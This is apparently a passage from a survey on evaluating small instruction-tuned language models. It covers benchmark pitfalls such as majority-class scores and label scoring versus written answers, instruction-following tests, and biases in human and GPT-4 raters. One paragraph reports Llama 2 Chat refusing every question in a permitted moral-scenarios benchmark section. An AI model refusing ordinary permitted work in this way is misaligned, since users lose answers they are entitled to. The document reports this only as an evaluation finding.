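If academic tuning fails mainly because it leaves out everyday requests, adding some should help. Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *LIMIT*, tested this on MPT-7B and MPT-30B, open pretrained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters. They used two kinds of tuning data:

- LIMA, a set of 1,000 open-ended questions with carefully selected answers, often several paragraphs long
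- two sets called Instruct, with 56,000 to 59,000 examples each, whose answers are usually shorter than a paragraph. The 7-billion-parameter model used the first version and the 30-billion-parameter model the third.

The evaluation used 34 academic benchmarks and 300 open-ended prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4, not a person, chose the better of two answers. The models tuned on Instruct did better on the benchmarks than those tuned on LIMA, and tuning on a random sample of Instruct (5,000 examples for the smaller model, 1,000 for the larger) gave benchmark scores as good as tuning on the full set. But GPT-4 more often preferred the answers from the models tuned on LIMA, as the first two rows below show.

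| Tuning data | Wins against LIMA alone, 7 billion (%) | Wins against LIMA alone, 30 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full Instruct set | 45.3 | 39.3 |
| Sample of Instruct | 40.9 | 20.5 |
| LIMA plus the sample of Instruct | 65.1 | 46.7 |

Models tuned on a mixture of LIMA and Instruct examples scored almost as well on the benchmarks as those tuned on the full Instruct sets. At 30 billion parameters, adding 1,000 LIMA examples to 1,000 Instruct examples raised the win rate against the model tuned on LIMA alone from 20.5% to 46.7%. With 300 prompts, that is close enough to 50% that the mixture may be as good as LIMA alone. The gain can't be due to having more data, since the full set of 56,000 Instruct examples did worse than the mixture of 2,000. The academic examples therefore seem to do little harm as long as the model also sees good open-ended ones.

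The 7-billion-parameter result looks even better, but it is weaker evidence about academic data. About three quarters of the first Instruct set came from conversations between people and an AI assistant, and much of the rest was also fairly general. The third version has many more maths and reading-comprehension datasets, so the 30-billion-parameter model trained on it is the better test of mixing academic and open-ended data. That model roughly matched LIMA in GPT-4's evaluation but did not beat it.

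GPT-4's preferences may also reflect style. Jha and colleagues noticed that models tuned on LIMA wrote longer answers with more bullet points, which GPT-4 is known to favour, but they did not check how much length explained its choices. Human raters might agree with GPT-4, but the study did not test this. It also trained each model only once per dataset.

### Whether very small models can learn both

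MPT-7B is near the upper end of the size range considered here, and a much smaller model might not have the capacity to learn both kinds of skill. Wei and colleagues found some evidence for this when they tuned decoder-only models of five sizes on about 40 academic tasks and tested them on unseen tasks. Tuning helped the two largest models, with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but harmed those with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. They suggest that learning the training tasks used up the smaller models' capacity.

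Later results make a strict capacity limit less likely. Longpre and colleagues tuned T5 models of several sizes on up to 1,836 tasks. Performance on MMLU kept improving as they added tasks, except in the smallest model, which peaked earlier. They conclude that even T5-Base, with roughly 250 million parameters, may have had unused capacity. But performance on the Held-In tasks peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, more so in smaller models, so there is some competition between tasks. T5's different architecture and the more varied data may explain why these small models did better than those of Wei and colleagues. Neither team asked people to rate the small models' answers.

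In *CLASS-IT*, Capone, Bondielli and Lenci (2025) pretrained far smaller models, of 100 and 140 million parameters, on about 91 million words, an amount meant to match roughly what a 10-year-old has heard or read. They then tuned the models on transcripts of telephone conversations, questions and answers about Simple Wikipedia articles, or both. Neither source consists of classification tasks, so this is close to the reverse of academic tuning.

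They tested the models in two ways. First, they trained each model further on up to 10,000 examples of each of several GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks. On every task, at least one instruction-tuned version did better than the version without instruction tuning, but the gains were small and no one version was consistently best. Second, they compared the probabilities the models gave to sentences or words, with no further training. These zero-shot tests covered grammar, world knowledge and tracking objects in a story, among other things. Instruction tuning brought no consistent improvement on these tests.

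Capone and colleagues suggest that, in models of this size, learning to converse or answer questions may weaken more general language skills. The small and mixed differences in scores fit that idea but don't establish it. The researchers did not test conversation or collect human ratings, so the models may have become better at answering people without the scores reflecting it.

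## What can an accuracy score hide in a small model?

Some accuracy scores are uninformative because a program could match them by giving every item the most common label. Researchers call that program's accuracy the majority-class rate. In the LaMini study, many models score at or near this rate on several of the 15 tasks.

### Scores that match a constant answer

The clearest case is MRPC, a set of 408 sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the two sentences are paraphrases. Wu and colleagues give results for 35 models, counting tuned and untuned versions separately. Thirteen of them score exactly 68.4%, or 279 correct answers. The 223-million-parameter T5 scores 31.6%, or 129 correct answers. The two counts add up to 408. Wu and colleagues don't list how many items have each label, but the obvious explanation is that 279 pairs have one label and 129 have the other, and that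 the 13 models gave the common label every time while T5 always gave the rare one.

The same thing seems to have happened on WiC, where the task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Sixteen of the 35 models score 50.0%, which is exactly 319 of the 638 items. Random guessing would produce exactly this score only about 3% of the time, so sixteen such scores suggest that the two labels are equally common and that these models gave the same answer to every item.

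MultiNLI has three labels, so a model that always gives the most common one scores at least 33.3%. The nine untuned GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Cerebras-GPT models score between 35.0% and 36.5% on its main test set. Their scores differ slightly, so they didn't all give a single label throughout, but always giving the most common label would probably score about 35%, and none of the models is far above that.

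Scores like these can't rank models. The table compares the smallest Cerebras-GPT with the untuned LLaMA, which is about 63 times its size.

| Test set | Score without doing the task (%) | Cerebras-GPT, 111 million (%) | LLaMA, 7 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 68.4 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| WiC | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| MultiNLI | about 35 | 35.1 | 34.4 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | about 50 | 58.4 | 77.5 |
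| HellaSwag | about 25 | 26.4 | 73.0 |

The two models look equally good on MRPC, WiC and MultiNLI, but LLaMA is far ahead on PIQA and HellaSwag. If raters preferred LLaMA's answers, that would not contradict the MRPC result, which doesn't rank either model above the other.

Differences near the majority-class rate can mislead too. T5's 31.6% on MRPC is 37 points below the score of the 13 tied models, but the gap reflects only which label each model gives. The tuned 77-million-parameter Flan-T5 scores 58.6%, also below the tied models' 68.4%, but it must have given both labels, and it may be better at telling paraphrases from non-paraphrases than a model that always gives the same answer. One remedy is balanced accuracy, which is calculated separately for each label and then averaged. On a two-label test, any model that always gives the same label gets 50%, however common that label is.

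A score at the majority-class rate doesn't prove that a model knows nothing about the task. With two labels, label scoring depends only on the sign of

$$g(x) = \log P(\text{yes} \mid x) - \log P(\text{no} \mid x)$$

Suppose $g(x)$ is about 3 for real paraphrases and about 1 for other pairs. The model distinguishes them well, but $g(x)$ is always positive, so the program records "yes" every time. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that during training, the probability a model gives the right answer can rise steadily without changing its accuracy until that answer becomes the most probable.

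Some evaluators try to correct for a model's general preference for certain labels, for example by measuring how probable each label is without the question and subtracting that from its score. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compares several corrections on eight classification datasets, using macro-F1, a measure that counts every label equally. The best correction raised Llama 3.1 8B's average from 30.6 to 46.7 and Mistral 7B's from 26.0 to 36.7. The models stayed the same, so their raw label scores had considerably understated their ability. However, an older correction lowered Llama's average to 5.7.

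### What moves an average

Averaging over many tasks doesn't remove this problem, because a few tasks on which the model starts near the majority-class rate can account for most of a gain in the average. Tuning on the LaMini data raised the average score of GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) from 53.0% to 63.0%, but the changes varied widely across tasks.

| Test set | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) |
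|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentiment analysis) | 49.1 | 93.5 | +44.4 |
| MultiNLI, second test set | 37.0 | 69.3 | +32.3 |
| MultiNLI, main test set | 36.5 | 67.5 | +31.0 |
| RTE (NLI) | 52.3 | 67.9 | +15.6 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 63.2 | 76.0 | +12.8 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 32.0 | 39.8 | +7.8 |
| ARC (science questions) | 28.5 | 35.8 | +7.3 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 33.1 | 39.1 | +6.0 |
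| SciQ (science questions) | 76.1 | 80.4 | +4.3 |
| WiC (word meaning) | 49.8 | 52.4 | +2.6 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 70.5 | 71.3 | +0.8 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 58.3 | 56.0 | −2.3 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 50.9 | 48.3 | −2.6 |
| WSC273 (pronouns) | 73.3 | 69.6 | −3.7 |
| ReCoRD (finding an answer in a passage) | 84.4 | 78.5 | −5.9 |

The changes across the 15 tasks add up to about 150 points, which is where the 10-point average rise comes from. SST, MRPC, RTE and the two MultiNLI sets account for about 136 of those points. On the other ten tasks, the average rose by only 1.4 points, from 55.7% to 57.1%.

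Before tuning, GPT-2 XL scored close to or below the majority-class rate on the five tasks that gained most. The gains are real, since no constant answer could score 93.5% on SST. But they don't show whether tuning taught the model to recognise sentiment or only to express it with the permitted labels. A model that could already distinguish good reviews from bad ones, but always assigned "negative" a higher probability, would have had much the same score before tuning.

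Tuning did help beyond those five tasks. Eleven of the 15 scores rose, and the median change was 6 points. The drops on ReCoRD and HellaSwag are unlikely to be due to chance, because each set has about 10,000 items. The drop on WSC273 is ten items out of 273, so it could easily be due to chance, as could the drop on WinoGrande.

For the two largest models that Wu and colleagues tuned, the average hides a loss.

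| Model | Change in 15-task average (points) | Average change on the five tasks (points) | Average change on the other ten (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | +10.0 | +27.2 | +1.4 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | +6.4 | +23.0 | −1.9 |
| LLaMA (7 billion) | +7.4 | +23.9 | −0.8 |

A team that chose only the other ten tasks would have concluded that tuning made GPT-J and LLaMA slightly worse. Both results are valid, but each depends on how many tasks of each kind the team included.

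Averaging within each type of task first, so that three NLI sets don't count three times, barely changes the result for GPT-2 XL. The average over the eight types that Wu and colleagues list still rises by 10.0 points, because sentiment analysis now counts for an eighth of the total instead of a fifteenth.

Another option is to rescale each score before averaging. Qian and colleagues use the formula

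$$r(y) = \max\left(0, \frac{y - b}{1 - b}\right)$$

where $y$ is the accuracy and $b$ is what random guessing would give, so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. On MRPC, $b$ would be 0.5, and a model that always gives the common label would still get 0.37. Setting $b$ to the majority-class rate of 0.684 brings that model down to 0. The tuned GPT-2 XL then gets 0.24 for its 76.0%, which better reflects how far it is from a constant answer.

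The way a benchmark is scored can reverse a ranking of models. Qian and colleagues compared six Norwegian models of 2 billion parameters that differed only in their pretraining text. They scored the models on the same classification tasks using two procedures, which differed in question format, measure, rescaling and averaging. The two rankings had a Kendall's correlation of −0.6, so they disagreed on 12 of the 15 pairs of models, and the model that came first under one procedure came last under the other. Because all four settings changed at once, the comparison doesn't show how much the averaging contributed. The models also had no instruction tuning. But the rankings diverged without any human raters, so a disagreement between a benchmark and raters could easily come from the benchmark's own settings.

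### Label probabilities and written answers

Label scoring also prevents a model from rambling, refusing or answering in the wrong format. Several teams have checked how often a model's most probable label matches the answer it writes.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, asked six instruction-tuned models to answer MMLU's four-option questions with a single letter. They recorded the most probable letter at the first token of the reply as one answer, and the option a trained classifier identified in the written reply as another. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, added Google's Gemma, shown in the first row of the table.

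| Model | Items where the two answers differ (%) | Accuracy by first token (%) | Accuracy by written answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Instruct (7 billion) | 56.8 | 30.2 | 50.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat (7 billion) | 51.4 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Llama 2 Chat (13 billion) | 35.3 | 40.2 | 47.6 |
| Llama 2 Chat (70 billion) | 13.2 | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| Mistral Instruct v0.2 (7 billion) | 10.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 |

Gemma scores 23 points below Mistral when answers are read from the first token's probabilities, which is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The gap is less than 3 points when answers are read from the text the models write. Most of the apparent difference in knowledge arises because Mistral usually starts its reply with the letter, as asked, while Gemma usually starts by repeating the word "Answer:". Reading the probabilities at a later token made Gemma's and Llama's choices only slightly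 more consistent.

In this table, label scoring makes every model look less accurate than it is, but it can also hide a failure. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat refused to answer any of the questions in MMLU's moral scenarios section, so its written accuracy there was zero. Label scoring still recorded an answer to every question, hiding refusals that a user would certainly notice.

Two of the LaMini researchers also worked on *Beyond Probabilities* (Lyu, Wu and Aji, 2024), a similar study that tested ten models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on three benchmarks. It compared written answers with two kinds of label scoring, one using the option's letter and the other using the whole option. Written answers sometimes scored higher than label scoring and sometimes lower. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the results for two 7-billion-parameter chat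 models were as follows.

| Model | Written answer (%) | Probability of the letter (%) | Probability of the whole option (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 60.5 | 55.7 | 27.0 |
| Vicuna | 22.3 | 20.1 | 32.2 |

Llama 2 Chat is far ahead of Vicuna when the models are judged by their written answers or by the letter they choose, but Vicuna is ahead when the program scores whole options. Someone who saw only the whole-option scores would choose Vicuna, the wrong model for truthful answers.

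The two research groups got different results for particular models, which suggests that the prompt matters as much as the model. In *My Answer is C*, the small Llama 2 Chat's most probable letter matched its written answer on just under half of the MMLU questions, while Lyu and colleagues found a match on 81.4%. Their prompt ended with the words "The correct answer is", so a letter was a natural next token. In the other study, the model was starting a new reply and could begin with "Sure". The mismatch rate therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, so an evaluator can't look it up for the model alone.

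Newer results are more favourable to label scoring. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, tested eleven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. They used five classification sets with between 3 and 151 labels. They compared letting the model write freely, counting unusable replies as wrong, with restricting it to the permitted labels. The choice rarely made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Replacing the labels with single letters did, lowering accuracy by 3 to 6 points on average.

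They also found that label probabilities contain useful information that written answers lack. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, confidence based on label probabilities was higher for the right one about 75% of the time. The figure was only 57% to 66% when the model was asked to state its confidence, or when confidence was measured by sampling several replies and counting how often they agreed. An evaluator who wants to know when to trust a small classifier is better off using the label probabilities.

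Scoring a model by its most probable answer and by the answer it writes can give equal accuracy even when the two answers differ on individual items, and how often they agree varies by model. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) asked models to rate general statements on a scale. Qwen3-8B's written rating matched its most probable one on 95% to 99% of items, but OLMo's matched on as few as 58%. Both models put nearly all of their probability on valid ratings, so formatting didn't cause the mismatches.

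Format failures have become uncommon in some settings but have not disappeared from small models:

- In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), 98.5% of the replies contained one usable label out of four. The models included large commercial ones, so the rate may be lower for small models alone.
- *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They sometimes added explanations despite an instruction not to, in up to 10% of replies for some models. The researchers counted those replies as errors.
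- *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) had models sort security threats into fixed categories. Smaller models gave more invalid answers, as did models prompted without their usual chat format. Some invented a category, and others gave a label that contradicted their own explanation.

An accuracy score can change with how the evaluator treats invalid replies. Suppose a model gives a usable label on 80 of 100 items and gets 72 right. Its accuracy is 90% if the evaluator leaves out the invalid replies and 72% if they count as errors. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* leaves invalid replies out of its agreement scores but reports how many there were, so readers can judge how much they matter. Label scoring could give a third figure, because it produces an answer for the other 20 items too.

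The two methods can also give different scores when the list of labels is longer. In *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 30.6 by raw label probability and 40.4 when the researchers matched the text it wrote to the nearest label. The same change in method lowered Mistral 7B's average slightly, from 26.0 to 23.7, so the gap between the two models grew from less than 5 points to nearly 17.

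Even a test with no format problems may measure something narrower than it appears to. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that Qwen3-4B, when trained to pick the right option without seeing the question, reached high accuracy on several popular benchmarks. It could do this because wrong options often differ from right ones in ways unrelated to the question. A model that has learned these differences can score well on multiple-choice questions but be unable to answer the same questions when a person asks them without listing options.

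### Solving a task and obeying an instruction

Most benchmark instructions match what a model would tend to do with the item anyway. On a sentiment item, the instruction is to identify the sentiment, so a model that recognises the type of task gets full marks even if it ignores the instruction's wording. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) separated the ability to do the task from the ability to follow instructions by giving models the same items with an instruction that conflicts with the usual task.

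They tested five instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8, 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on three tasks:

- For multiple-choice questions, the usual instruction asks for the correct option and the conflicting one asks for an incorrect option.
- For sentiment analysis, the usual instruction asks whether a text is positive or negative and the conflicting one asks for the opposite label.
- For arithmetic word problems, the usual instruction asks for the answer and the conflicting one asks for twice the answer.

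They used three datasets for each task and three wordings of each instruction, and averaged the results over the wordings. Everything else in the prompt stayed the same.

Their main measure is the instruction-following failure rate, or IFFR. Let $y$ be the true answer to an item, $\hat{y}^{s}$ the model's answer under the standard instruction and $\hat{y}^{ns}$ its answer under the conflicting, non-standard one. Then

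$$\text{IFFR} = P(\hat{y}^{ns} = y \mid \hat{y}^{s} = y) = \frac{|\{\hat{y}^{s} = y\} \cap \{\hat{y}^{ns} = y\}|}{|\{\hat{y}^{s} = y\}|}$$

IFFR is the share of items solved under the usual instruction on which the model gives the true answer again after being told to give a different one. A high IFFR is bad. The measure includes only solved items because a model that can't do the task will often fail to give the true answer anyway, which would look like obedience.

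On Multi-class Sentiment, a set of 3,276 social media comments and similar short texts, the smallest model scores 88.1% under the usual instruction and the largest scores 90.2%, so an ordinary benchmark would rate them almost equally. But when told to give the opposite label, the smallest model still gives the true one for about 2,760 of the roughly 2,890 texts it had classified correctly, an IFFR of 95.7%. The largest does so for about 80 of roughly 2,960, an IFFR of 2.7%.

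| Test set | Usual accuracy, 0.8 and 27 billion (%) | IFFR, 0.8 billion (%) | 2 billion | 4 billion | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Multiple choice* | | | | | | |
| RACE-Middle | 70.2 and 95.0 | 95.7 | 98.0 | 80.7 | 25.1 | 4.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 65.0 and 97.5 | 79.8 | 92.1 | 36.1 | 20.1 | 0.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 57.5 and 96.9 | 70.6 | 83.6 | 30.8 | 15.7 | 1.4 |
| *Sentiment* | | | | | | |
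| Multi-class Sentiment | 88.1 and 90.2 | 95.7 | 89.8 | 29.5 | 20.0 | 2.7 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 82.5 and 92.0 | 93.6 | 84.1 | 36.8 | 49.9 | 8.6 |
| FinancialPhraseBank | 93.4 and 99.5 | 97.7 | 94.1 | 32.5 | 57.3 | 2.4 |
| *Arithmetic* | | | | | | |
| MAWPS | 27.0 and 93.6 | 60.8 | 24.2 | 25.2 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Calc-asdiv-a | 35.4 and 97.1 | 60.1 | 24.2 | 29.7 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| MultiArith | 8.7 and 97.0 | 60.7 | 21.5 | 19.9 | 5.2 | 17.7 |

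The largest model has a much lower IFFR than the smallest on every set, but IFFR does not always fall steadily as models get larger. On MultiArith, it rises from 5.2% at 9 billion parameters to 17.7% at 27 billion, although the larger model solves far more of the problems. On Rotten Tomatoes and FinancialPhraseBank, the 9-billion-parameter model does worse than the 4-billion-parameter one.

Those averages hide very large differences between wordings. For the 9-billion-parameter model on FinancialPhraseBank, the mean IFFR is 57.3% and the standard deviation across the three wordings is 47.5 points. Since IFFR can only range from 0 to 100%, one wording must have scored about 6% or less and another about 85% or more. The model could follow the instruction, but whether it did depended on the wording. Most of the widest spreads occur at 4 and 9 billion parameters, so a developer choosing a model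 of that size can't learn much from a single prompt.

### What IFFR measures less well

A model can have an IFFR below 100% without obeying. If a conflicting instruction confused a model and it guessed, its IFFR would be about 50% on sentiment and 25% on four-option questions. The 9-billion-parameter model's 25.1% on RACE-Middle could therefore come from guessing or from obeying most of the time. This may also explain why the 2-billion-parameter model has a higher IFFR than the smallest one on all three multiple-choice sets. The smallest model makes more errors of every kind, and under this instruction an error counts as obedience.

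The problem is greater in arithmetic. Farajidizaji and Raina compare the reply with the original answer and don't check whether the model doubled it correctly. If the answer is 12 and the model writes 19, that counts as following the instruction. This probably helps explain the 2-billion-parameter model's low figures on arithmetic, about 24% against more than 80% on the other tasks. Some of these figures are also based on very few items. On MultiArith, the model solves about 6% of 180 problems under the usual instruction, so its IFFR covers roughly 11 problems.

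For sentiment and multiple choice, the researchers compared the probabilities of the permitted labels at the first token instead of letting the model write an answer. This raises the same difficulty as with Gemma and Llama. One instruction was to determine the correct sentiment first and then output the opposite. A model that would have written "positive, so the opposite is negative" would be marked as disobeying because of its first word, although the prompt also asked for only one word. The scoring method can't fully explain the results, because the models did write their answers to the arithmetic problems, and the smallest still had an IFFR of about 60%.

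The researchers also switched off the models' option to reason in writing before answering, so a small model had to work out the sentiment and reverse it before producing its first token. If it could reason first, it might follow the instruction more often.

All five models come from one family, so models trained by another developer could show a different pattern. For sentiment and arithmetic, the researchers ran the smaller models on their own software and the two largest through an outside service, which makes those comparisons across sizes slightly less reliable.

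Nobody rated the models' answers to open-ended requests, so the study doesn't show that a high IFFR leads to low human ratings. A connection is plausible, though. People seldom want a wrong answer, but they often want something other than the most familiar response to a piece of text. For example, a user may paste in an exam question and ask for clearer wording, but the model answers the question instead, a habit that a standard benchmark can't detect.

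### Misleading and irrelevant prompts

Earlier experiments found the same behavior in older models. Webson and Pavlick (2022) reported that models did about as well on NLI with irrelevant or misleading instructions as with proper ones. They took this as a sign that the models weren't using instructions as people do. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) then tested how people respond to the same kinds of prompt.

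The researchers recruited participants online and gave each one a single test item, followed by four control items. A misleading prompt showed two sentences but asked about something other than entailment, such as whether they shared many words. The researchers chose the sentences so that the correct answer to this question was always the opposite of the correct NLI answer. An irrelevant prompt put an unrelated remark between the sentences, such as one about boiling bonito flakes, and left the participant to choose yes or no.

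People and models responded similarly to irrelevant prompts. When the prompt was a remark about the inflections of Middle English, people gave the NLI answer 79% of the time, and the 11-billion-parameter models T0++ and Flan-T5 did so 83% of the time. Since people also do NLI without being asked, a good score with an irrelevant prompt isn't evidence that a model ignores instructions.

When a misleading prompt asked for something other than natural language inference (NLI), people generally answered the question they were asked, so their NLI accuracy was low. T0++ and Flan-T5 tended to do NLI anyway. When the prompt asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, NLI accuracy was 0% for people, 60% for Flan-T5 and 100% for T0++. GPT-4 was closer to people overall, though its results varied a lot between prompts, and it did NLI every time on this one. Each misleading instruction had only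 five sentence pairs, so the figures for single prompts are rough.

Training on NLI can't be the whole cause, because T0++ was not trained on it and still defaulted to NLI. Webson and colleagues did not test the 783-million-parameter Flan-T5 from the LaMini study. If it behaves like the larger version, its 87.4% on RTE includes items it would have answered the same way whatever the prompt asked.

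## How far can human raters and automatic judges be trusted?

When a benchmark and human raters disagree about a small model, the raters may be wrong. They may overrate a fluent, confident answer if they don't check its facts. The best-known evidence comes from models trained to imitate ChatGPT.

### Models that imitated ChatGPT

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on ChatGPT's answers, most of them from conversations users posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. Three workers judged each pair. In about 70% of pairs, the majority rated the tuned model's answer as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

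The team also ran three benchmarks: MMLU, Natural Questions (short factual questions about topics in Wikipedia) and HumanEval (writing short programs). The tuned models did the same as or worse than the untuned ones on all three, and more ChatGPT data did not help. On Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31, the results were as follows.

| Tuning data | LLaMA, 7 billion | LLaMA, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
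| None | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT's answers to all kinds of requests | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

Gudibande and colleagues conclude that crowd workers responded to ChatGPT's style, which the imitation models had learned, and missed the factual errors. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, the most heavily tuned version 81%, and a second ChatGPT answer 83%. GPT-4 judged the tone authoritative in 57% of untuned LLaMA's answers and 98% of the most heavily tuned version's. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitation model both explained how one machine-learning method improves on another. Both gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the imitation model's explanation was completely wrong. A crowd worker who had never studied the subject would have been unlikely to notice.

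The evidence for this explanation is indirect because the accuracy figures come from the benchmarks, not from fact-checking the answers the workers read. The benchmarks may also overstate the loss. Natural Questions counts only exact matches with a reference answer, so a correct reply in a full sentence could lose marks, as it could under F1. The team suspects that conversational training conflicts with the format of the tests. It also left coding prompts out of the human test because crowd workers can't review code reliably, so the workers could not see the weakness that HumanEval measures.

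In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) got a different result on MMLU with similar data. They too tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on shared ChatGPT conversations, and they had GPT-4 grade the tuned model's answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10.

| Tuning data for LLaMA (7 billion) | MMLU (%) | GPT-4's average grade |
|---|---|---|
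| None | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| About 3,000 selected conversations | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| The full set, about 77 times as much text | 47.1 | 6.00 |

Here, the full set of conversations did raise MMLU accuracy, so imitation can improve benchmark scores. But GPT-4's grades support the other half of the argument. The first few thousand conversations more than doubled the average grade and barely changed MMLU accuracy. The rest added almost 10 points on MMLU and almost nothing to the grade. Someone who looked only at the grades would have thought the last two models about equally good.

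The LaMini models imitate gpt-3.5-turbo in the same way. The tuned LLaMA's average rose only because of gains on NLI, sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection, and its slight loss on the other tasks is closer to what Gudibande and colleagues found. None of the three benchmarks in their study tests NLI or sentiment analysis, so the study suggests that raters can overlook gaps in a model's knowledge, but not that a low NLI score would have revealed those gaps.

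### What expert raters found

Experts who check each claim can catch errors that crowd workers miss. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, had four experts compare responses from two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The team tuned one version on LIMA, the set of 1,000 long, carefully selected answers that Jha and colleagues also used, and the other on the same answers after GPT-4 had shortened them. The experts sorted each pair of responses into one of five categories.

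| What the experts found | Share of pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| Both accurate, and the long-answer model's response better because it has more detail | 11.5 |
| Both accurate, with different information | 16.5 |
| Both completely inaccurate | 21.5 |
| Only the long-answer model invented facts, in order to extend its response | 32.5 |
| Only the long-answer model invented facts, in the core of its response | 18.0 |

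In about half the pairs, only the model trained on long answers made something up. Asked about Einstein's major works after 1915, it started correctly and then listed nonexistent papers on the quantum theory of the zinc and silver atoms. Ghosh and colleagues think the model had learned to write long answers and invented material to fill them when it ran out of knowledge.

The five categories make the long-answer model look somewhat worse than it was, because none covers a pair in which only the short-answer model was wrong. In one such pair from the researchers' examples, the models were asked why Apollo 13 failed. The long-answer model correctly named a ruptured oxygen tank, while the short-answer model said that the spacecraft had crashed into the water and left the crew paralysed.

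These results also cast doubt on the study by Jha and colleagues, where GPT-4 usually preferred models tuned on LIMA to models tuned on shorter answers. Those were different models, and nobody has checked their answers for invented facts. But the same training data led a model of similar size to state invented facts, and a single overall preference may not reflect such errors. Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 score helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement separately. It rated the short-answer model as more factual and more helpful than the long-answer one, though the short-answer model may have lacked depth.

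### Fluency and correctness

Separate scores for each criterion are useful because small models do much better on some criteria than on others. In *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?*, Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann (2024) tuned three models on a cleaned version of the Alpaca data and tested them on 20 tasks, from classification to writing titles, with 15 items each. Three people rated every answer from 1 to 3 on three criteria: whether it read naturally, whether it was related to the prompt and in the required format, and whether it was correct. The table gives the English results, rescaled to 0–100.

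| Model | Naturalness | Relatedness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (13 billion) | 99 | 73 | 47 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 99 | 72 | 40 |
| GPT-SW3 (6.7 billion) | 99 | 79 | 35 |

The team also tuned and tested the models in Swedish and on a mixture of the two languages. Across all twelve combinations, naturalness was 98 or 99 and correctness ranged from 32 to 47. Because every model wrote fluently, raters could not use fluency to tell which one was right more often.

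The order of the models also depends on the criterion. GPT-SW3 did best on relatedness and worst on correctness. A weakness of single overall grades, such as the A–D grade in the LaMini study, is that the winner depends on how much weight each rater gives each criterion, and two careful raters could reasonably disagree.

### Length and formatting

Larger and newer collections of votes show how strongly people's choices go together with the look of an answer. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. They modelled the chance that answer A beats answer B as

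$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f \, \Delta_f\Big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Each model has a strength $\beta$. For each feature $f$, such as length or the amount of bold text, $\Delta_f$ is the difference between the two answers in standard deviations, and $\gamma_f$ measures how strongly that difference goes with winning.

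With all the features in the formula, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning. The same increase in vocabulary variety was associated with 17% higher odds, and in length with 8%. These effects are modest for a single vote, since 11% higher odds means beating an otherwise equal answer 52.6% of the time instead of 50%. But a model that uses bold text in every answer gets that advantage in every vote. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Adjusting for formatting alone moved the small Qwen3-8B from 80th to 102nd.

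Formatting doesn't necessarily mislead voters. A better model may also organise its answers better, in which case adjusting the ranking for formatting removes some real quality. Zilinskas and colleagues checked the models' benchmark results and found no sign that the adjusted ranking matched them more closely than the unadjusted one. They recommend publishing both rankings. Separating the two explanations would require changing the formatting of answers while keeping the content the same.

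Length was more strongly associated with human preference in *RSI Arena* (2026), where the longer answer won 72% of 999 votes. Across the ten models, the correlation between typical answer length and human rating was 0.78, and the three lowest-rated models often gave short answers. According to the study, extended reasoning followed by a brief reply can raise a model's benchmark score but lower its human rating.

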